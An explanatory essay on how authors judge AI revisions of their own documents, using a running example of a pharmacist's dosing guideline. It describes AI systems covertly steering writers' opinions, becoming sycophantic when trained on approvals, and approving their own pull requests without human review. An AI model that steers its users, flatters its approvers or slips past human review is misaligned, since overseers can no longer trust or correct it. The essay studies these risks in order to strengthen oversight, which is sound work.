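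The AI wrote two thirds of its paragraphs from only a rating or bullet points, which is drafting rather than revision. For the remaining third, it had the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to "improve" or "rewrite" it without changing its length. Across the 20 qualities that readers scored from 0 to 100, the average shift was 5.9 points for "improve" and 4.5 for "rewrite", compared with 9.8 when the AI worked from bullet points and 10.2 when it had only the rating. Giving the AI a finished text therefore roughly halved the distortion. But whichever input the AI received, writers edited fewer than 30% of its paragraphs and preferred its version more than half the time.

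In a second study, Röttger and colleagues tested whether a warning would make writers more careful. They gave 669 new writers the same task, and three quarters of them had to acknowledge a warning before editing and again before choosing. Depending on the group, the warning mentioned effects that people dislike, such as seeming more extreme, effects they welcome, such as clearer writing, or both. No version reliably changed how often the writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. Each group had fewer than 200 people, so the study could have missed a small effect. The warnings also described only what AI tends to do in general, and a note attached to the sentence that had become more extreme might work better.

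The writers may also have felt that they were already in control. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI that suggested text as they typed. The researchers had given the AI a strong opinion on the subject. These writers did not notice its influence, and felt fully in control because they could edit the final text. In the logs of 1,291 writing sessions, topics that the AI had suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly. An author who judges an AI's revisions can also change anything in the text, and so could feel in control and miss the AI's influence in the same way.

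Writers may have good reason to choose the AI's version, though. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs and let them pass any part of it to the paragraph's author, who would supposedly receive triple the amount and could return some. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the author had used AI. In another study, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved people's opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Both advantages were greatest where the AI had most distorted the writer's own paragraph, and AI-assisted paragraphs with little distortion were no more persuasive. Someone who wants to win an argument might reasonably choose the less faithful version, but in a dosing guideline, extra persuasiveness is useful only if the dose is right.

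### When a more faithful text is less popular

Since warnings had not helped, Röttger and colleagues tried to change what the AI wrote. They worked on the effect that made writers seem more extreme, with 769 new writers and an AI that worked only from bullet points. Adding 113 words of instructions about preserving the writer's position reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could be chance. They then tried *reranking*, which means generating several texts and picking the best by some measure:

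1. The AI writes ten candidate paragraphs from the writer's bullet points.
2. A reward model (a model trained to predict people's ratings) predicts where readers would place each candidate on a scale from 0, strongly against the proposal, to 100, strongly for it.
3. A second reward model uses the bullet points to predict where readers would place the paragraph that the writer would have written alone.
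4. Software gives each candidate a penalty for seeming more extreme or more moderate than the writer, and picks the one with the smallest penalty.

If *s* is the predicted position of a candidate and *t* that of the writer's own paragraph, the candidate is more extreme by

*δ* = |*s* − 50| − |*t* − 50|

and its penalty is *w* × |*δ*|. The factor *w* is 0.688 if the candidate is more extreme than the writer and 0.448 if it is more moderate, because 68.8% of writers in the first study had objected to seeming more extreme and 44.8% to seeming more moderate. Suppose the writer's paragraph would be at 70. A candidate at 80 is 10 points more extreme and gets a penalty of 6.9, while one at 56 is 14 points more moderate and gets 6.3. The software would pick the second.

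Reranking reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's paragraph, from 58.9% to 48.8%. It removed about 27% of the AI's gains in confidence and clarity, and 17% of the gain in how knowledgeable the writer seemed. The more extreme a writer seemed to readers, the more confident and clear they seemed too.

So the writers probably wanted to be clear and didn't want to seem extreme, but the clearer wording also seemed more extreme. The same thing can happen in a technical document. Suppose the pharmacist wrote "consider reducing the dose in older patients" and the AI proposes "reduce the dose in older patients". The new sentence is shorter, clearer and more confident, but it turns a matter for the doctor's judgement into an order. If the pharmacist judges it as prose, she will accept it.

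A team that measures an AI by its approval rate would also have drawn the wrong conclusion from this experiment, because writers less often approved the version that represented their positions more faithfully.

### Who is the better judge of an author's style?

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether writers recognise their own style, using wedding vows, apology letters and other texts in which people care about sounding like themselves. Their 81 participants each wrote two texts alone. For four others, they supplied notes, received an AI draft, and spent at least two minutes editing it to match their own style.

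The researchers measured style with an embedding model trained to place texts by the same author close together. Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style and away from the AI's, but the edited drafts were still much closer to other AI text than to what the participants had written alone. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than the unaided writing of the person who had edited them. Yet the participants rated the edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally true to their style.

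There are good reasons to doubt the measure. Baumler and colleagues tested whether it could match a text to another by the same person among 81 candidates, and it ranked the right one first 45% of the time. Chance would give about 1%, so it detects something real, but it still missed more than half the time. There were only two short samples of each person's writing, written for different tasks, so wedding vows might be compared with an apology. Edits that introduced unusual punctuation and probable typing errors also brought drafts closer to the person's measured style. A writer may never have thought of her typing errors as part of her style, so being glad to lose them doesn't mean she has misjudged it.

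The participants' judgements may be unreliable too. Baumler and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for well-known signs of AI writing, such as certain words or dashes, and missed other signs. A second embedding model led to the same conclusions as the first. The sample left out anyone who never edited a draft, so it may overstate how much attention people usually pay.

When an author says "This sounds like me", she can mean that she is happy to put her name to the text, or that other people would recognise it as hers. She is the final authority on whether she is happy with it, but she can be wrong about whether others would recognise it. The best judges of that would probably be people who know her writing, and Baumler and colleagues did not ask any.

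An author who has come to hear the AI's prose as her own also can't rely on an unfamiliar style to alert her to changes in meaning. This is an inference, because Baumler and colleagues did not test whether people who misjudged the style also missed such changes.

### Which way will an expert lean?

Most of the people who preferred the AI's paragraphs were members of the public writing about subjects they had not chosen. Their median rating of their own knowledge of the issues was 56 out of 100. They had spent minutes on their paragraphs, while an expert may have spent months on a guideline. If effort creates attachment in writing as it does with origami, the expert should be more attached to her text than they were to theirs.

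Expertise probably pushes the same way. Yaniv's more knowledgeable students gave advice less weight. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) paid researchers and students to prepare abstracts for an imaginary conference. When participants didn't know where an abstract came from, they edited AI-written ones less than human-written ones and found them more readable, but those with a PhD edited the AI text more extensively. Telling participants the source also changed their behaviour. The abstracts were not the participants' own, so the experiment is evidence about expertise and fluency but not about attachment to one's own wording. Even so, the 63% preference for AI text among lay writers is probably too high for an expert judging material in her own field.

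But the advice experiments may overstate an expert's resistance to AI revisions. Yaniv's students saw only a date, not the adviser's reasoning. An AI's paragraph includes its reasons, and Röttger's readers found such paragraphs far more informative than the writers' own. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, they should discount a fluent, well-argued revision less, but this is untested here. One could test it by offering authors the same changes with and without explanations, and including some faulty changes with persuasive explanations to see how these affect the number of faults authors accept.

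An expert's response also depends on what the revision changes. She has good reason to reject a wrong dose if she notices it, but usually has only taste to help her choose between two correct sentences. In the advice experiments, people who knew nothing about the adviser's quality gave advice a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions and 0.35 on questions with a definite answer. This suggests that the pharmacist will yield more readily on wording than on doses. The dangerous changes are therefore those that look like rewording but alter an instruction, like the one that drops "consider".

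Her preference may also shift over time. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) measured *psychological ownership*, the feeling that something is "mine", among 176 people who wrote an email alone and then a proposal and a cover letter with AI help, in varying order. Although the AI offered only one sentence at a time, and only on request, ownership was 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale for the two texts written with AI. Part of that drop could come from the type of text, because people wrote different types with and without AI. Another comparison in the study avoids this problem. Half of the participants received suggestions that imitated a sample of their earlier writing, and they felt 0.43 points more ownership than the other half while using about five percentage points more AI text.

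An author who accepts one revision after another may therefore feel less and less that the document is hers. She could refuse too many changes at first and accept too many later, without deciding to be more lenient. If the AI imitates her style, she might not notice the shift, because the text would still feel like her own as more of it came from the AI. This is a guess, since no experiment described here followed authors through repeated revisions. A team could look for the pattern by comparing an author's early and late decisions on similar changes.

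A direct test of attachment would offer the same change to the author and to an equally qualified person who had not worked on the text. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) describes such a test with AI models as the authors. Each model decided whether to accept a correction to its own draft, and a fresh model decided on the same correction. The researchers had verified that every correction was good. In the first comparison, on 27 drafts, both groups accepted 84.0% of the corrections. In a later one, the authors refused 15.3% and the fresh models 20.4%, a difference that could be chance. When authors refused, they almost always pointed to a flaw in the correction. A model simply preferred its original only once.

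The result may not carry over to human authors, who have careers and reputations that a model lacks, but the same design would work for them. All the corrections in the test were good, so it could detect only wrong rejections. To find out whether authors also accept bad corrections, researchers would have to mix in changes they knew to be faulty.

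## How much does one expert's verdict vary, and what does a model learn from it?

Even an author with no preference between her own wording and the AI's may judge the same change differently on different days. If a team also uses her verdicts to train the AI, her mistakes can shape every later revision.

### Code that the projects had already accepted

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study that gives some idea of how much expert verdicts vary. METR mainly wanted to find out whether AI code that passes automated tests is good enough to merge. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests of a coding benchmark. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them where any change came from, though they may have recognised some.

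The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though their own projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, becomes 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI changes that had passed the tests was only roughly half.

The formula for the approval rate shows what the division assumes. If *a*, the share of sound changes accepted, is 0.68, and *b*, the share of faults accepted, is zero, then

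0.34 = (1 − *q*) × 0.68

and *q*, the share of faulty changes, is 50%. If the maintainers let through one fault in ten, *q* rises to about 59%. The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 changes. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example anywhere from 43% to 63%.

The refusals have several possible explanations. One maintainer may refuse what another once accepted, or the same person may have changed their mind. The projects' standards may have risen. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automated checks, and some of the old changes may already have been faulty when they were accepted, like the merged code in Cognition's audits. METR's data can't separate these explanations, because no two maintainers reviewed the same change and nobody reviewed one twice. The maintainers also hadn't written every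 line they were judging, so they were not strictly author-judges.

Many of the refusals were probably close calls. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable. When a change is nearly good enough, a small difference in standards can determine whether it is accepted.

### Agreement beyond chance

To find out how much a verdict depends on who gives it, two people have to judge the same changes. But the share of changes on which they agree is misleading when they approve nearly everything. Suppose the pharmacist and a colleague each approve 180 of 200 changes:

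| | Colleague approves | Colleague refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Pharmacist approves** | 164 | 16 |
| **Pharmacist refuses** | 16 | 4 |

They agree on 168 changes, or 84%, which sounds good. But two people who each approved 90% of the changes at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the judges cover:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

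A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The pharmacist and her colleague each refuse 20 changes, but only four of these are the same, and chance would produce two. A colleague who approved everything without reading it would agree with the pharmacist on 90% of the changes, more often than her real colleague does, but would have a kappa of 0.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that kappa's estimate of chance agreement is based on how often each judge gives each answer. Kappa can therefore be low even when two people agree on most items, if one answer is rare. For example, in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two experienced reviewers read 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers, without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them.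 They gave the same label 73.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.18. One found 91 uses annoying and the other 66, but only 19 annoyed both, compared with about six expected by chance.

Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, is less sensitive to rare answers and was 0.86 for the same reviewers. The two statistics are compatible because the reviewers agreed that most uses were fine but seldom agreed on which ones weren't. A hospital mostly needs agreement about which changes to refuse, so it should also count the refusals its judges share.

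### The same change, judged twice

A team with only one judge can still measure how consistent she is. Some time after she has judged a set of changes, the team mixes a few of them in with new ones and counts how often she gives the same verdict. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this with 40 items from each batch. One reviewer repeated their own label 76% of the time and the other 84%. The first reviewer therefore agreed with their own earlier labels only slightly more often than the two reviewers agreed with each other.

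In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the overall quality of a research idea from 0 to 10, then rate it again, unannounced, after a longer gap, typically about three weeks. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score both times. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than ordinary fluctuation.

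Experts are more consistent with their own earlier judgments than non-experts are, but not by a great deal. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled social influence techniques in texts and later relabelled some of the texts. Their agreement with their own earlier labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to kappa), averaged 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts. Some inconsistency is welcome here, because people who learn from the work will change some of their labels.

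Judges are much more consistent when the rules are definite. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a single annotator who corrected a program's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents, a task close to judging an AI's changes. When the same phrases came up again weeks or months later, the annotator chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time. But repeated phrases are the easiest case, and the figure doesn't show that a second annotator would have made the same choices.

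Consistency can also differ between parts of one task. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and repeated the task months later. The expert made the cuts in much the same places the second time but gave the segments different labels. The pharmacist might notice the same altered sentences each time but make different decisions about whether to accept them.

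Showing a judge the same changes twice gives a lower limit on her error rate. If a change is either sound or faulty, and she accepts it once and refuses it once, one of the verdicts must be wrong. A pharmacist who reverses herself on 20% of repeated changes has therefore got at least 10% of her verdicts on them wrong. But a judge who never reverses herself may still be wrong. If she fills in the missing words about kidney function from memory both times, she will accept the fault twice. She may also remember her first verdict, especially on a text she knows well, and repeat it without judging the change again.

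### Standards that move

Some reversals happen because the judge's standard has changed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build AI products grade a model's output. Most were checking how well the model had picked out names from 100 tweets. Like the experts Husain describes, they worked out many of their criteria while grading. The researchers called this *criteria drift*.

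Participants sometimes added a criterion because they saw a new kind of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted an existing one to fit what the model tended to produce. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns. One of the two also gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades, so an expert's verdicts can stay the same even after their standard has changed.

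A judge who adds a criterion has often learned something. If the pharmacist discovers at the 80th change that the AI drops conditions, she should look for missing conditions from then on and recheck the first 79. Relaxing a criterion because the AI keeps failing it is more worrying, because the AI's habits then determine the standard. Even the judge may find it hard to tell which has happened. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts dropped some of their criteria while reviewing outputs, and raises the question of whether they had changed their standards or were only reacting to the examples in front of them.

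The largest study of drift, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), found that people became stricter. It analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and choose the better answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. The analysis covered only models that never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so newcomers with higher standards can't be the whole explanation. The rise remained after Chen and colleagues allowed for the difficulty and content of the questions, which voters wrote themselves.

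Yet in 2024, when voters did pick a winner, the stronger model won as often at the end of the period as at the start. People had changed their standard for a good enough answer, but not their judgment of which answer was better. An author who asks "Is this sentence better than mine?" may therefore judge more consistently than one who asks "Is this sentence good enough?", although nobody seems to have tested this with authors.

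A fixed set of items can reveal drift. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much stricter voters had become each month, then subtracted that estimate from each model's results. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The pharmacist's hospital could do something similar by mixing the same 20 changes into her work every few months. If she accepts 18 of them in January and 14 in June, a fall in the AI's approval rate over the same period doesn't show that the AI has got worse.

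### Models that learn the person

When a few people write most of a model's training data, the model can learn their personal habits along with the task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, showed this with BERT, an early language model, and three datasets written by hired annotators. In one dataset, BERT recognised the five most productive annotators from their questions alone, with scores between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1.

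Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by annotators whose work it had not seen in training. In a collection of science questions, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions. Results for the other two collections were mixed. In two of the collections, adding a few questions by the most productive annotators to the training data raised accuracy on those annotators' questions by 10 to 20 points, so their questions were not simply harder. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, using quiz questions about television shows. They left out each of ten question writers in turn, and accuracy fell for nine of them.

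These annotators wrote the examples, while an author-judge only accepts or refuses what an AI has written. A yes or no reveals much less about a person than a sentence does, and BERT is tiny by current standards. The results still suggest that if a team trains a model on the pharmacist's verdicts and tests it on more of her verdicts, a high score may mean only that the model has learned to predict her. Both studies recommend testing on data from people who contributed nothing to the training data, but a team with one judge has no such people.

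Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) face the same limit in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their statistical test helps researchers decide whether an AI can replace human judges, and it normally needs at least three people. For teams with a single expert, they offer a version that treats the expert's labels as the truth and checks whether the AI matches them better than a non-expert does. If the expert overlooks missing conditions, an AI that also overlooks them will score better than a non-expert who notices them.

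### Training on the author's approvals

A team can use the pharmacist's recorded verdicts to train the AI to propose more of what she accepts. Of the 20 faults in the original 200 changes, she caught 14 and missed 6. Suppose the 14 are of kinds she always catches, such as wrong units, and the 6 are of kinds she never notices, such as missing conditions. If the training works perfectly, the AI stops making the kinds of faults she catches and proposes sound changes in their place.

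| 200 changes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes proposed | 180 | 194 |
| Faults she catches | 14 | 0 |
| Faults she misses | 6 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 88.5% | about 95% |
| Faults that enter the guideline | 6 | 6 |

The AI has improved, from 20 faults to 6, but the guideline is no safer because the pharmacist was already catching the other 14. She used to catch 70% of the AI's faults and now catches none. The approval rate has also risen to about what a flawless AI would get, so the hospital may decide that the revisions need less checking.

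Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for what such training does. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgements of its output.) In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each output by *e*^(*βr*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the output's reward and *β* is how strongly the training pushes towards high rewards. Let *g* be 1 if an output shows a certain behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the frequency of the behaviour by

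Cov(*g*, *e*^(*βr*)) / *Z*

where Cov is the covariance across the untrained model's outputs, and *Z* is the average of *e*^(*βr*). A behaviour becomes more common if it tends to go with a high reward and less common if it tends to go with a low one.

In the guideline example, let *r* be 1 for every change the pharmacist accepts and 0 for every change she refuses. The share of unseen faults then goes from 6/200 to

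6*e*^*β* / (177*e*^*β* + 23)

As *β* grows, this approaches 6/177, or nearly 7 faults in every 200 changes. The unseen faults become slightly more common because they earn the same reward as the sound changes she accepts, so both replace the changes she refuses. The table assumed that only sound changes would replace the refused changes. On either assumption, training does not reduce the unseen faults.

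They could increase much more if the author likes their effect on a sentence. If the pharmacist prefers firm instructions, she may be more likely to accept a change that drops "consider" than a neutral rewording, and training will then teach the AI to drop the word more often. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong, can grow in the same way. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward models often scored agreement with a false belief higher than a correction, and the difference in scores predicted which way training would shift the model's behaviour.

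The AI can also learn from wrong rejections. If the pharmacist believes an outdated maximum dose is correct and rejects every correction to it, the AI learns to stop proposing the correction. Her approval rate goes up again, even though the guideline is still out of date.

Training on human approval doesn't always make a model sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that people's recorded preferences sometimes favour validation, but often in cases where agreement was appropriate. Training had a clearer effect with AI judges, making the model more sycophantic when the judges' instructions described good values in terms of validating people or correcting them less. This experiment used only one base model and a selection of instructions.

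An AI may also become more agreeable without training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models with a stored profile of the user tended to agree with that user more, although GPT 5.1 did not. A team that lets the AI read the author's past verdicts before each revision might see a similar effect.

The pharmacist also sees the AI's proposal before she has decided what the sentence should say. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who correct an AI judge's scores tend to accept the scores they see, even wrong ones. If a team then trains the AI on these corrections, the AI learns partly from its own opinions.

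An expert who judges changes one at a time may also miss harm that builds up over a whole document. Zamaraeva and colleagues found "rather than" seven times as often in research papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Each reviewer was annoyed by only about one use in ten, but about half of the 2026 papers probably contain at least one use that would annoy a given reviewer. People and reward models that compare AI answers tend to favour the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that training on such comparisons made it common, because each comparison covers a single answer and can't account for the effect of repetition across many. This is a conjecture, and the open model Tülu 3 did not use the phrase more after such training. But an author who approves softened sentences one at a time could teach an AI to soften a whole chapter in the same way.

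Random inconsistency probably does less lasting damage than a blind spot. If the pharmacist refuses 9 sound changes for no particular reason, those refusals will mostly average out over thousands of verdicts. But if she misses the same kind of fault every time, more verdicts will reinforce the model's learning that the fault is acceptable.

When an expert's standard shifts between rounds, it is hard to tell whether training has worked. Zhang and colleagues used researchers' first-round ratings to adjust an AI that selected research ideas. In the second round, the researchers rated the new selection 0.29 points higher, but they also rated the unchanged idea 0.44 points higher. After correcting for this shift, Zhang and colleagues found no sign of a gain, though the 95% confidence interval (−0.77 to +0.45) does not rule out a modest one.

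### When one person's standard is the aim

For some purposes, a model should learn one person's standard. A novelist who wants an AI to match her voice doesn't need it to learn the average taste of ten other novelists. If the pharmacist decides that the hospital's guidelines should say "give" and not "administer", a colleague's preference for "administer" doesn't make "give" an error. Husain's advice to appoint a single expert is also strongest in cases like these.

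Some evidence suggests that models can learn one person's preferences. *PersRM-R1* (2025) describes a small reward model that learns what a person likes from as little as one example. The model reached about 94% accuracy on two benchmarks, while a general-purpose reward model scored below 70%.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two researchers with PhD-level training each rate 2,000 research ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings. When shown two ideas that the person had rated differently, the models picked the preferred one 77% and 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But each researcher's model also predicted the other researcher's choices about 75% of the time, so most of what the models learned was apparently common to both people.

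Gu and colleagues then used the reward models to train idea generators. One researcher preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older general model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. These results could easily be due to chance.

Besides scoring each idea for taste, they had another AI model check it and lower its reward if, for example, it misrepresented earlier research or presented an expected result as established. The system also rewrote each idea in neutral language before scoring it for taste, so that persuasive wording couldn't raise the score. Extra checks like these may make the output less popular. Röttger's reranking made paragraphs more faithful, but writers chose them less often.

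A hospital could follow the same plan by training its AI on the pharmacist's preferences about wording and using other evidence about doses. It would first have to separate the two, because she might refuse a sentence for being ugly or for being dangerous. METR asked its maintainers to give a main reason for each refusal, such as poor code quality or a failure to fix the problem, and the pharmacist could do the same. But her reasons would not reveal the 6 faults she missed, because she accepted all of them.

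## How do other professions treat people who review their own work?

The six faults the pharmacist missed don't show up in her own verdicts, so someone else has to find them. Several professions already bring in someone else when people would otherwise review their own work. Their rules differ in strictness and purpose. Some are meant to prevent biased decisions, some to keep the trust of outsiders, and some only to make sure a second person has looked.

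### Editors who submit to their own journals

Editors of academic journals are often active researchers, and in a small field the best place for an editor's paper may be the journal she edits. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, allows this only if somebody else handles the peer review, independently of the editor. COPE quoted this guidance to a journal whose editor-in-chief had submitted a manuscript, and also recommended publishing a note that describes the process. In another case, COPE recommended a similar policy from the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) to a publisher. Under that policy, a colleague manages the manuscript, and the editor should "recuse himself or herself from discussion and decisions about it".

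The reasoning is clearest in a case that COPE discussed with the editor of a journal devoted to a single form of treatment. He was a leading researcher in that treatment and wanted to publish his own paper in the journal, because no other suitable journal reached the people in Europe who used the treatment. The journal normally sent papers like his to two reviewers, at least one of them from outside. He could have insisted on two outside reviewers, but he would still have chosen them himself. He was confident that he would choose severe ones, but he worried about appearances and asked, "how can I make this be seen to be objective?"

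The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advised the editor to have an associate editor run the whole review of his own paper, while accepting that nobody could remove bias completely. When someone suggested taking the names off the paper, the editor replied that the field was so narrow that any reviewer would know who had written it. COPE therefore suggested that he be open about the process by publishing a commentary on how the review had worked. The journal adopted the advice as its policy.

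An author who judges an AI's revisions of her own material and picks her own second reader has the same problem as this editor. Even if she picks a strict reader, nobody else can tell that the reader is strict.

If editors took part in reviewing their own papers, COPE considers that review compromised and recommends a new one, even after publication. It recommends a published note if the paper stands, but the journal may have to correct or retract it. The rule against this is hard to follow in small fields. Almost the whole editorial board had co-authored the manuscript that prompted this advice, so few people at the journal were left to handle it. The journal's policy allows for a guest editor or another expert in such cases.

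Journals also value *editorial independence*, the principle that editors decide what to publish without interference from owners, advertisers or others with a stake in the content. This principle does not address whether editors may judge their own papers. That is covered by rules on conflicts of interest, which require them to step aside. A pharmacist with the final say over a guideline she wrote could be fully independent of the hospital's managers and of the company that sells the AI, and still have a stake in the text.

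An ordinary author can refuse a change that a referee wants, argue against it, or withdraw the paper. If the author refuses, the editor can decline to publish, but doesn't normally publish a version the author rejects. A substantive change therefore needs both to agree, whereas an author-judge decides alone.

### Auditors and the books they kept

Investors and lenders rely on auditors to check accounts that they can't check themselves. An auditor whose firm prepared the accounts would be looking for the firm's own mistakes. The *Code of Ethics 2026* of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) has applied since July 2026 and follows an international code. It defines a *self-review threat* as the risk that accountants "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgement" on which they now rely. The earlier work can be their own or a colleague's.

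The test for accountants is whether a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that they can still follow the profession's principles, including objectivity. Nobody has to show that they were actually biased. Auditors, whatever their own state of mind, must also avoid circumstances that would make such a person doubt their independence. The editor in COPE's case had the same worry.

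When a threat is too great, accountants must remove its cause, reduce it with a safeguard or give up the work. ICAEW's examples of safeguards against self-review include:

- having a suitable reviewer from outside the team check the work or advise on it
- using different partners and teams, with separate reporting lines, for the audit and for other services to the same client
- bringing in another firm to do or redo part of the work
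- getting an authority, such as the tax office, to clear the result in advance.

The reviewer must be objective too. ICAEW sees a self-interest threat if two partners review each other's audits, and an intimidation threat if the reviewer reports directly to the partner whose work is under review. A hospital could easily create either situation, by having two pharmacists swap guidelines or by asking a junior to check the head pharmacist's. A partner who has led an audit must also wait two years before becoming its quality reviewer. (Separate rules require audit partners to rotate.)

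The rules become stricter as more people depend on the accounts. If the client is a *public interest entity*, such as a company listed on a stock exchange, ICAEW bars the audit firm from providing any service that might create a self-review threat, regardless of safeguards. For other clients, the firm may keep the books only if the work is "routine or mechanical", meaning the client has made any necessary decisions and the work needs little or no professional judgement. The firm must also deal with any remaining threat. It may not value a client's assets if the valuation is highly subjective and would materially affect the accounts.

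Stakes and judgement would also be sensible criteria for deciding when an AI's revisions need a second reviewer. The pharmacist could safely judge renumbered headings alone, but a maximum dose requires professional judgement, and patients depend on it. Auditors' rules would require at least a second person to review the dose.

ICAEW also says a self-review threat may arise from technology that accountants or their firm developed using their own knowledge or judgement. An AI that a hospital trained on the pharmacist's verdicts fits this description. When she checks its revisions, she is partly checking her own past decisions.

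*Threats and Safeguards*, from the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants, describes a real case in which an auditor, X, was a sole practitioner and also owned a tax and advisory firm, TCA. The firm kept the books of about ten of X's audit clients, so X might have been responsible both for preparing their accounts and for the audit opinion on them.

X answered that TCA's staff managed the bookkeeping and took instructions directly from the clients. Each client's financial officer signed a letter confirming that the accounts followed those instructions before the audit began. X could produce the letters and records of who had done the bookkeeping and who had done the audit.

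But nobody could establish whether the staff had worked for TCA or for X's audit practice at the time, or who had given final approval to TCA's work. TCA had no engagement letters (the contracts that set out what a firm will do), so the clients may not have known they were dealing with two firms. ISCA recommended that TCA issue separate letters to all these clients, in addition to the safeguards X had described, such as putting a TCA manager in charge of the bookkeeping from start to finish.

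This remedy is fairly mild, since X still owned both businesses. ISCA's case refers to an older version of the accountants' code. Under ICAEW's current rules, TCA could keep the books only if the work was routine and the client was not a public interest entity.

An author who directs an AI and then approves its changes is in a position like X's. She can truthfully say that she did not write the changes. But if she told the AI what to change and what to leave alone, some of the decisions in the revision are hers, and a colleague reading the finished guideline would have trouble telling which. Keeping her instructions to the AI would at least make it possible to tell.

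### Approving a change you asked for

On GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting code, programmers propose changes in a *pull request*, and a project can require other people to approve it before anyone merges it. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors cannot approve their own pull requests. Programmers also cannot approve a pull request from Copilot, GitHub's AI coding agent, if they gave Copilot the task.

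For approvals, GitHub treats a person who requests a change from an AI much like a person who writes one. Its guide to reviewing Copilot's work says that the person who asked Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but that approval does not count towards the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* also says that another reviewer must approve the pull request.

In 2022, GitHub introduced a related restriction that lets organisations stop automated workflows from approving pull requests. Without it, GitHub (2022) explained, a user could have a workflow supply the approval and then merge "a change that was not reviewed by another user". GitHub wants a second person to have looked at the change, but doesn't assume that programmers overrate their own code.

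Small projects can easily avoid the rule. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that projects have to turn on required review, and that by default it does not apply to administrators. A project's founder is usually an administrator. Hashimoto and Sumner could therefore have merged their AI-written changes under GitHub's standard settings without anyone else's approval.

GitHub's rule also covers the person who requested the change, but not the person who wrote the code being replaced. Suppose the pharmacist's guideline were a file on GitHub. If she asked Copilot to revise it, somebody else would have to approve the revision. If a colleague asked, her approval would count in full, and the project could even name her as the file's *code owner* and make her approval compulsory. Nobody could then alter the file without consulting the person who knows it best, but she could also block a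 correction to her own mistake.

The reviewer who approves a programmer's code may soon be an AI. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) began giving full automatic reviews to pull requests from Copilot's own agent. The following month, it announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let the AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Neither announcement mentions an exception for code that Copilot wrote. If there is none, a programmer could ask Copilot for a change and have Copilot supply the only required approval, so no second person would need to review it.

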